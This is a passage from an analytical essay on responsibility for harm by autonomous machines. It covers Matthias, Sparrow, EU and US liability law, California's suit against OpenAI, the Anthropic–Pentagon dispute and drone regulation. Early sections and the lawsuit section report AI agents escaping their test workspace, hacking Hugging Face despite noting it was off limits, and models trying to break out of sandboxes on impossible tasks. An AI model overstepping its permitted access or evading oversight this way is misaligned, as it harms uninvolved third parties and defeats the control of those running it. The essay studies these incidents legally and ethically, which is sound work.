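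He was wrong, or at least out of date, about where subsidiary intentions come from. He thought a machine derived them by rules its programmer had specified, but no programmer at OpenAI wrote a rule leading from an impossible task to an attack on another company. The 700 agents working towards a shared aim also do not look like the infrequent malfunction he allowed for. Everything in the agents may in some sense have come from people, through the data and the training, but that did not enable those people to predict or prevent what the agents did.

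Premise 4 requires only harm that neither the maker nor the user chose. In these tests, OpenAI and Anthropic were each both the maker and the user of their own models, and neither had chosen the companies that its models attacked. The tests are much better evidence for the premise than the Zaporizhzhia strike, and they differ from the cases in which people used Claude to attack others.

Both companies, however, had told their models to hack something and had switched off safeguards that normally block hacking. Anthropic found that its safeguards would have blocked the three incidents in its first review, and it thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But when it gave models simulated programming jobs that were unrelated to hacking and could not be finished within the rules, Mythos 5 tried to break out of its permitted workspace in 59% of runs, while Mythos 5.1 never did.

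## Who answers for the harm

Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to break into Hugging Face, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in a test. If a burglar had done the damage, the victim would have known whom to blame. According to premise 5, responsibility for such harm is hard to assign, so makers have less reason to prevent it. Some philosophers go further and think an autonomous machine can cause harm for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible, which they call a responsibility gap.

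### Machines that their makers cannot predict

Matthias (2004) named this problem in *The responsibility gap*. He starts from a principle most people accept, that it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control, meaning that they know the relevant facts and could choose to act differently. This principle gives clear answers for ordinary machines. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is to blame, because everyone knows how to use a candle. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame, because no user could have expected that.

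Responsibility is harder to assign when a machine learns. Matthias imagines a robot dog that can change the way it walks. It learns that galloping saves its battery, gallops round the flat and injures a small child. The manufacturer never programmed it to gallop, and the parents only switched on a toy. He also imagines lifts in an office tower that learn from the building's traffic and leave an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. Their maker may be able to prove that average waiting times will fall, but cannot predict what the lifts will do on a particular morning. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so Matthias does not count them as manufacturing faults.

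The argument depends on three claims: people are responsible only for what they control, neither the maker nor the operator has enough control over a learning machine, and the machine itself cannot be held responsible. Matthias concentrates on the loss of control. He admits that some harms have never been anyone's fault. If a technician on Earth loses a Mars rover in a sandstorm, for example, society bears the cost. He worries that learning machines will make such cases common.

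He also concedes, in a footnote, that the lift company might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He calls this a different point, but it matters a great deal to the victims. Anyone could have predicted that a robot dog which experiments with its gait near toddlers might knock one over, even if nobody could have predicted that it would gallop.

### Sparrow's war crime

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It has detected their surrender, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should be charged when the aircraft does it.

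The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. If the aircraft also learns from experience, it can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow thinks blaming the programmers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.

Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unreliable. But he argues that if a machine really chooses its own targets, the commander would be punished for the machine's decision.

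The last candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow thinks punishment requires an offender who can suffer in a way that people would take seriously, and no existing weapon comes close. A machine that could suffer like that would in effect be a person, and an army that sent it into battle would no longer be sparing its soldiers.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commander's control but not mature enough to take the blame. The comparison also suggests a reply to his argument. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children and using them to fight. The judges did not need to decide who controlled each child's actions, because sending children into battle was itself a crime. Sparrow could respond that this is a different crime, and that it still leaves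 nobody responsible for a particular death.

Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He thinks the enemy and their grieving relatives are owed this. He allows for accidents, but concludes that it would be unethical to use a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible.

### Four replies

The simplest reply is that people are responsible for choosing to use a machine they can't predict, even if they don't control each thing it does. A drunk driver may have no control over the car by the time it hits someone, but he controlled how much he drank. This reply works well when the user knew the risk, but less well when nobody had reason to expect that kind of harm. In those cases, Sparrow's complaint about unfair punishment has some force.

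In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard (2021) argues that people on both sides have too rigid an idea of responsibility. He sees it as a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. Holding someone responsible can mean blaming them, but it can also mean asking them to explain themselves or put things right. The maker of the robot dog can explain why it sold a toy that teaches itself to run, and pay for the child's treatment, whether or not it deserves blame. Tigard therefore rejects the idea that responsibility always depends on control over the outcome. An apology and compensation would not satisfy Sparrow, however, because he wants to know whom to put on trial.

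A third reply is to assign responsibility in advance. A general could sign a document accepting responsibility for whatever the aircraft does. On this reply too, responsibility doesn't require control, since a person can take it on voluntarily. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, thinks the military chain of command can solve Sparrow's problem, because it already divides responsibility among people at different levels. But a general might get a lieutenant to sign instead, so the person who signs needs enough authority to refuse to use the weapon. A signer with that authority also has a strong reason to demand more tests, which is the incentive that is missing according to premise 5.

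In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) argue that people need not lose control of an autonomous machine. They set two conditions for meaningful human control. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and knows that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects.

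Neither condition requires a person to operate the weapon directly. A drone that reliably breaks off its attack when soldiers surrender might meet both without a pilot. An officer who approves strikes too fast to check them is in the loop but probably does not have meaningful control.

Sparrow's aircraft fails the first condition because it carried on after the surrender gave it a decisive reason to stop. Many of OpenAI's agents fail it too, because they carried on after writing that Hugging Face was off limits. The second condition is harder to judge. Some people at OpenAI knew that the agents could hack and that outsiders would hold the company to account, but it is doubtful that anyone there understood the agents well enough. The theory gives engineers a goal, but it does not close the responsibility gap for a system already built badly.

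### A drone that hits an ambulance

Sparrow himself does not see a clear responsibility gap in the Zaporizhzhia strike. In the Jacobin interview *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he doubted that the drone was fully autonomous, because people had decided to attack gas cylinders, chosen the petrol station and launched the drone. If he is right, those people are responsible.

Suppose instead that an army sends a drone to destroy military trucks, and it destroys an ambulance. The maker of the drone's recognition software is to blame if it never tested the software on ambulances. It has a good defence if it tested carefully, found that the software mistook one ambulance in 500 for a truck, and told the army. The volunteers who wrote the autopilot helped to keep the drone in the air, but they had no say in what it attacked.

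The dealer who sold the airframe may have thought it was for surveying. If he knew it was for the army, he shares responsibility for arming the army, though he had no reason to expect an attack on an ambulance. The drone's users, the soldiers who launched it, are to blame if they programmed it with the wrong road or ignored a warning, but probably not if they followed orders and had no reason to doubt the plan.

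The commander chose the road, the hour and the type of target. If each flight passes two ambulances, 250 flights will pass 500, and the commander should expect the drone to attack one of them. Matthias dismisses this kind of statistical knowledge because it can't guarantee what a machine will do on a given occasion. But a commander who orders 250 flights is deciding about all of them together, and can know that an ambulance will probably be hit without knowing which one. The commander can then choose another road.

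A gap in responsibility remains only if everyone involved took proper care and the drone still attacked for a reason that no reasonable test would have revealed. That could happen, but it is much rarer than cases where several people were each a little careless. Those cases are difficult because each person can blame the others.

### When the user is guilty

Plain misuse leaves no responsibility gap, because the user is guilty. A burglar who flies a surveyor's drone is responsible for what he does with it. His guilt leaves open whether the drone's maker shares the blame, since two people can be at fault for the same harm.

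Responsibility depends a lot on what the maker knew about the user. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit in which a woman identified as Doe says ChatGPT fed a user's delusions and helped him plan violence. Police later arrested him, and he faces four felony counts over bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. Doe says she had reported him to OpenAI, which acknowledged that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account. If that is true, OpenAI knew far more about him than ArduPilot's volunteers know about the strangers who download their code. The Canadian province of British Columbia has also sued OpenAI, alleging that it failed to report violent activity on ChatGPT by the person who carried out a mass school shooting, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face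 hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

In California, a careless act can count as a cause of harm if it was a "substantial factor" in causing it, even if it was not the only cause. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) cites this test, but courts have yet to decide how far this kind of reasoning extends to chatbots. In late November, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that established law does not recognise the claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

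### Foreseeable misuse and defective products

Product liability law avoids some of these arguments about blame. Under strict liability, a victim has to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A company can therefore owe compensation for something it did not control.

A product can be defective even if the victim was not using it as intended. People stand on chairs to change light bulbs, so a sensible manufacturer makes chairs that can bear it. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a US appeals court held that a carmaker had to design for collisions because they are foreseeable, even though they are not part of a car's intended use. A maker generally has a good defence if the misuse was bizarre or someone had substantially altered the product. Deliberate crimes are more difficult, because a court may decide that the criminal's choice, and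 not the design, caused the harm.

Sellers can be liable too. In 2020 a California court held Amazon strictly liable for an exploding laptop battery because the company was an integral part of getting the battery to the customer. A battery is a physical object, and it has been less clear whether software counts as a product. Twelve cases that a San Francisco court coordinated in February 2026 may help settle this for chatbots. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs say that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous and harmed its users psychologically, for example by reinforcing delusions.

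The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and the directive covers products that go on the market after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

Under the directive, courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, which includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a lapse of concentration. They must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. Under the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes. The maker of Matthias's robot dog could not escape liability just by saying that the dog had taught itself to gallop.

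Several other changes bear on premise 5. A court can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if the product's complexity makes this excessively difficult for the victim to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. A maker can be liable for failing to supply a security update. A third party's contribution to the damage, such as a hacker's, doesn't reduce what the maker owes the victim. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it back on the market takes on a manufacturer's liability. Houkes similarly treats people who communicate a new use plan as designers.

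The directive does not cover free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. ArduPilot's volunteers would therefore normally be exempt, while a company that sold a drone running their code could be liable for its faults. The directive is also little help against deliberate misuse, since a drone is not defective merely because someone drops a grenade from it. Only individuals can claim, for injury, damaged property or lost data, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on another law.

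### The EU AI Act

To prevent harm, the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to assess and reduce the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It defines such misuse as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Misuse in this sense need not be wrongful. It includes a tired nurse running a child's scan through a program meant for adults.

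*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on its intended use, so many AI agents may fall outside the category. The paper finds relatively little in the Act about malicious misuse, though a voluntary code for makers of general-purpose models calls for extensive precautions.

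They also argue that the Act assumes the makers and users of a system have clear roles, and that agents blur those roles. When Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's offices, it lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The losses were small, but they could have come from the model, the software around it, the people who gave it a budget, or the customers who talked it into bad deals. It may be that no one involved knew enough about what the others had done to prevent the losses.

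The Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the supplier is an army or a private company. The software that mistook the ambulance for a truck would be exempt if it was only for the army. A program sold to both soldiers and fire brigades would still have to meet the Act's rules for its civilian use. The laws of war still apply to attacks on ambulances, but the EU's main law on AI does not require the makers of purely military systems to consider foreseeable misuse.

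### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the OpenAI Foundation and the company, OpenAI Group PBC. Its main claims are that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about how safely it tests its models, and that its testing is a public nuisance. In California, a public nuisance is a harm that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people.

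The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could hack and often took destructive or deceptive steps to finish a task, that it removed their safeguards for testing, and that it ran them in an environment with known weaknesses and too little oversight. OpenAI had also warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. In the weeks before the break-in, according to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.

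OpenAI says that AI agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). This is compatible with the state's theory, because a company that sets thousands of agents to hack without their usual safeguards can expect some of them to attack the wrong computers, even if nobody at OpenAI could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta used his press conference to reject the idea that "we can pass off the blame to machines". His objection is the first reply to the responsibility gap, that people are responsible for the decision to run the machine.

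The number in the complaint that attracted most attention came from OpenAI, which told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. In one of the more serious incidents the state describes, OpenAI's models reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June. This is good evidence that the July attack was foreseeable if OpenAI knew about the incident at the time, but better evidence of poor monitoring if it found out only later.

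OpenAI replied that the state seemed to be singling it out for a problem that all the leading AI companies have found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The company says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that it also denies obstructing the state's investigation and says it has found no other incident as severe. Other companies having the same problem might show that OpenAI was no more careless than they were, but it also makes the danger harder to call unforeseeable. A better defence might be that the form of the attack was new. Even Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called it "very weird and unprecedented".

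No court has ruled on either claim. California is seeking court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices, the return of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, about the cost of the AI processing used in METR's investigation. The state may well count violations differently, for example by including misleading statements, but the orders and the return of profits probably matter more than the penalties to a company of OpenAI's size.

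California's laws let the Attorney General sue on the public's behalf, but private plaintiffs can find it harder to bring such a case. In 2025 a Hawaii resident asked a federal court to stop OpenAI from offering its products there until it took safety measures. The court found that he lacked standing, the personal stake a plaintiff needs to sue, but let him amend most of his claims, according to Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025).

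The case weakens premise 5, because the state had little trouble deciding whom to sue. OpenAI had made the models, run the test and chosen the safeguards. If a customer had been running the agents on another company's computers with a third company's software, California would have had to work out what each of them knew. Even now, OpenAI holds much of the evidence. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could produce a fuller account of what happened, because OpenAI would have to disclose records to the state. If the two sides settle before trial, the public may never see those records.

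## Who sets the limits: companies or governments

California's lawsuit may change how OpenAI tests its agents, but it came four months after the agents broke into Hugging Face. If makers' good intentions aren't enough, somebody else has to set limits before harm occurs. An elected government is the obvious candidate, though governments also use these tools and sometimes want fewer limits than the makers do. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fell out with Anthropic over two limits on the department's use of Claude.

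### The two uses Anthropic refused

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into its work. The Pentagon was already using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security agencies. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It permitted offensive hacking and foreign intelligence analysis, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

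That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two.

The company's chief executive gave a different reason for each refusal. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but wrote that today's AI models were not reliable enough to control them. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon improve the technology. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle, even where the law allows it. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can now combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

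### The government's response

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work. Or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

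Anthropic still refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and accused it of endangering American lives. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

The government had rarely used these powers, and only against foreign companies. In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, Rozenshtein (2026) noted a week before the announcement that the only previous order under one of the laws concerned a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. The Pentagon's conduct also makes it hard to believe that it saw Anthropic as a saboteur. Emil Michael, the official who wrote the case for the designation, emailed Amodei the day after it took effect that the two sides were "very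 close" to agreeing on a contract.

They never signed one. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, the Pentagon made a deal with OpenAI instead.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She held that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The law before her defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit that description. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to military contractors.

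A federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, by two votes to one. The law it applied covers "any person" who may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that the definition depends on what Anthropic does, whatever its reasons.

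Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant hostile or deceptive manipulation, and warned that the government could now threaten any contractor that openly enforced a lawful restriction it disliked.

The Washington ruling leaves one designation in force, so defence contractors may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, although other federal agencies may. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

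The two courts also weighed Anthropic's control over its models differently. Michael had warned that the company might alter or disable Claude during a military operation. Lin found undisputed evidence that it could not. Once Anthropic hands over a Claude Gov model, it cannot see the military's requests, change the model or shut it down, and its two limits are only promises in a contract. The government later dropped the claim, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), but the appeals court considered it enough that Anthropic trains the models and could supply an altered version later.

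The Pentagon tests each new version before using it, and Lin saw no explanation of why such tests would be inadequate. The tests might still miss a refusal that occurs only in rare conditions. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. The description is fair, but it applies to every large AI model, including those of the suppliers the Pentagon kept.

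A maker's power to stop misuse looks like a defect to a customer who needs uninterrupted service. Anthropic can close accounts, which makes the public version of Claude safer, but an army that relied on the same arrangement would have to worry that its software might stop working during a battle. The majority opinion, quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), calls this prospect "deeply sobering". National Law Review points out that on the majority's reading, a software company could be a supply chain risk merely because it can cut off customers who don't pay. SpaceX might then be a supply chain risk too, because it can disconnect Starlink terminals, an ability that was very useful to Ukraine.

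### Who should decide

The maker's best argument for setting limits is that it knows how its system fails. A crane hire company can refuse to let a builder lift ten tonnes with a crane made for five, however urgent the job, without being accused of trying to run the building site. Amodei conceded that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

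Michael disputes that Anthropic asked for so little. He says that at a meeting in December 2025, its leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any other say over operations. But if Michael's account is accurate, the arrangement would have been poor, because an officer facing incoming missiles can't wait for the company to answer a call.

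The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Rozenshtein, a law professor who later filed a brief on Anthropic's side, says that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the air force an F-35 fighter and then decide which missions the plane could fly. Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, reports that Michael called Anthropic's position "undemocratic" on the grounds that Congress makes the rules and a company should not add its own. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank allied with the administration, agrees that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But Thayer objects that the military can't be sure what it can do if a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses.

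A company with the power to veto bad uses of its AI can also veto good ones. Rozenshtein imagines a future president who wants to use AI from xAI, Elon Musk's company, to process asylum claims, but xAI refuses. People who supported Anthropic might then want the government to be able to drop its supplier.

The comparison with the F-35 works better against Anthropic's refusal to assist with surveillance than against its refusal on autonomous weapons. Lockheed Martin would certainly tell the air force if the plane broke up above a certain speed. Anthropic's warning that its models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons is similar, and the Pentagon could test it. If the models improve enough, that reason for refusing disappears. The surveillance dispute is about how much the state should know about its citizens, and an AI company has no special expertise in that. It can reasonably decline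 to do the work, but it has no better claim than anyone else to decide what the law should be.

The two sides' claims are compatible in principle, since Anthropic can keep its limits and the Pentagon can buy from someone else. Rozenshtein proposed this in February, Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Lin said that the Pentagon was free to switch. The dispute became so serious because the government also tried to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic.

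That makes refusing riskier for every other maker. Seventeen former national security officials, from Republican and Democratic administrations, asked the appeals court to reconsider. In their brief, quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argue that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" may lead to a designation. A rich company may be able to take that risk, and the appeals court noted that Anthropic's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the Pentagon excluded it. A start-up with one large military contract would probably remove the safeguard.

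### Google and Project Maven

In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter saying that the company should not be in the business of war. They objected to its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out people, vehicles and buildings in video from military drones, so that analysts did not have to watch every hour of it. About a dozen employees resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

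Other contractors, including Palantir, continued the work. In February 2025 Google removed the promise from its principles, arguing that democracies should lead AI development and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together. No law required Google to consult anyone outside the company.

The protest changed Google's conduct for less than seven years and did not stop Maven, but it gave the staff of AI companies an example to follow. Although Google and OpenAI were competing with Anthropic for the same military customers, employees of both companies filed a brief supporting Anthropic in March 2026, in their personal capacities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

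### Leaving it to Congress

A weakness in Michael's argument about democracy is that the Pentagon was the user in this dispute, so if it decides which uses are acceptable, the user sets its own limits. "All lawful uses" is only as strict as the law, and Congress wrote much of American surveillance law before AI could monitor millions of people at once. The Pentagon does have a policy requiring human judgment over the use of force, but a defense secretary can change it.

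Rozenshtein concludes that Congress should set the rules. A company's limits bind the government only until it finds another supplier, but a law would still apply after a change of supplier or president. Congress already attaches conditions to the weapons it pays for. It could specify what the military may buy, what companies must or must not build into AI they sell to the government, and what the military must report about its use of AI.

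O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, suggests that the executive branch should need congressional approval before deploying advanced AI in the functions where abuse is most likely. Congress would then not have to foresee every bad use in a statute. But legislators would have to judge a great deal of technical material, often in secret, and a party that controlled both Congress and the presidency might approve whatever the president wanted.

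O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, describe a provision that Senator Mark Kelly added to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. The panel's approval doesn't make them law, and for now contracts set many of the limits. Lawfare calls this "regulation by contract" and considers it profoundly inadequate. For example, after a public backlash, OpenAI used social media to announce changes to key terms of its Pentagon deal.

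### How governments limit civilian drones

Governments have had longer to make rules for small drones, and these rules rarely restrict governments themselves. In the United States, owners must register any drone that weighs more than 250 grams, and any lighter drone they fly for work. The fee is $5. Registration lets investigators find the owner of a drone that crashes into a crowd, and lets the authorities tell beginners the rules. But someone who plans to use a drone for burglary can avoid registering it or remove the number.

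Remote identification deals with part of this problem. A drone in flight broadcasts an identifier, its position, height and speed, and the position of its pilot or take-off point. Anyone nearby can receive the signal on a phone, but only the authorities can match the identifier to a name. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began enforcing its rule requiring these broadcasts in March 2024. The European Union has required similar broadcasts from many drones since January 2024, and Britain began phasing in its own requirement in January 2026.

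Remote identification helps police find and approach a neighbour who flies a drone over gardens, or a tourist who flies one too close to a runway. It doesn't help against people who build drones from parts, who can leave out the transmitter, or soldiers, who would switch it off. Even against careless pilots, the rule achieves little if nobody monitors the signal. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2024 that many local police forces knew little about remote identification or how to use it in an investigation.

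Flight restrictions forbid drones near airports, over emergencies and in other sensitive places. Unlike the geofences that DJI built into its drones, a legal restriction doesn't prevent a flight. In January 2025 a man flew his drone towards a wildfire in Los Angeles despite a restriction, lost sight of it and hit a firefighting plane, tearing a hole in its wing. Prosecutors charged him, and he pleaded guilty. In December 2018 reports of drones closed London's Gatwick airport for more than a day and disrupted the journeys of about 140,000 passengers, but the police never established who was responsible.

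Enforcement is also limited. Between October 2022 and June 2024, the FAA proposed fines totalling about $341,000 against 27 people. It receives more than 100 reports of drones near airports every month. Some of these reports are mistaken, and the agency often responds with a warning or more training, but a reckless pilot still has little reason to expect a fine.

American law limits who may stop a drone flying towards a stadium. It treats a drone as an aircraft, so a police officer who shoots one down may be committing a crime, and jamming its radio is generally illegal too. In 2018 Congress let the departments of Justice and Homeland Security seize or destroy drones that threaten certain places. In December 2025 it extended similar powers to state and local police who have the right training and equipment.

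Jamming works well against an ordinary camera drone, which will usually land or fly home when it loses its signal. It wouldn't stop a drone like those in Zaporizhzhia, which had no radio link to jam. Police would need a net, a gun or another drone to stop one, and the wreckage might fall on the people they were protecting. In Ukraine, jamming has been effective enough to push both armies towards drones that can finish an attack without a pilot.

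The United States has also restricted drones by where they are made. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones and their main components. Companies need this approval to legally sell a new model that contains a radio. The following month the commission exempted some models until the start of 2027. Americans can still fly the foreign drones they own, and shops can sell models that already had approval.

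US restrictions on foreign-made drones are meant to stop a foreign maker, or its government, from collecting data through drones used in the United States or disabling them. They may also help American manufacturers, who have struggled to match DJI's prices. They have very little to do with misuse by the owner. A stalker can look through a bedroom window just as easily with a drone made in California, and anyone who wants to arm a drone can use a model bought last year.

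### Export controls and the chip in Zaporizhzhia

Export controls are meant to keep a tool out of a particular country. The United States has restricted sales of computer chips to Russia since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but Russia still sent drones containing Nvidia's Jetson Orin to Zaporizhzhia. A small, cheap computer on general sale is about the hardest kind of product to control, because a reseller in a third country can post one in an envelope.

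The controls probably make each module more expensive and slower to get, but they have not cut Russia off. Economists at the Kyiv School of Economics estimated that in the first ten months of 2023, Russia's imports of the goods it most needed for its weapons were only about 10% lower than before the sanctions. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of Congress were pressing that month for stricter controls on AI chips, mainly because they were worried about advanced chips reaching China. Those chips are easier to track than a Jetson Orin because they are far more expensive and most buyers are large data centres.

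### Whether rules bind only the law-abiding

A common objection to all of these measures is that they burden harmless users without restraining dangerous ones, who ignore them. A surveyor pays the fee, fits the transmitter and stays away from the airport, but a terrorist does none of this, and the Russian army ignores American export law.

This is largely true of a determined attacker with money and skill. But many people who do harm with drones are careless or only mildly malicious, like the man who flew towards the fire, and small obstacles matter more to them. Even a determined attacker has to build the drone himself or buy it through a middleman to get round a rule, which takes time and money and gives someone else a chance to notice. It is hard to say how much crime this prevents, because nobody counts the attacks that people abandon.

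Rules also make violations easier to see. Before remote identification, police who saw a drone over a row of back gardens couldn't tell whether it belonged to a burglar or a surveyor. Once honest pilots broadcast who they are, a drone that broadcasts nothing attracts attention, and an officer can stop its pilot for that alone, without having to prove that he was planning a burglary. To do this, the police need a receiver and must know how to use it.

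It is harder to see how a tool is being used when the user is the government. A neighbour can see a drone, but only people with a security clearance would know if an agency had used an AI model to compile files on millions of citizens. Anthropic wouldn't know either, because it can't see what the military asks Claude Gov to do. A law against such surveillance would therefore need inspectors with access to classified systems, or a duty to report to Congress like the one Rozenshtein proposes.
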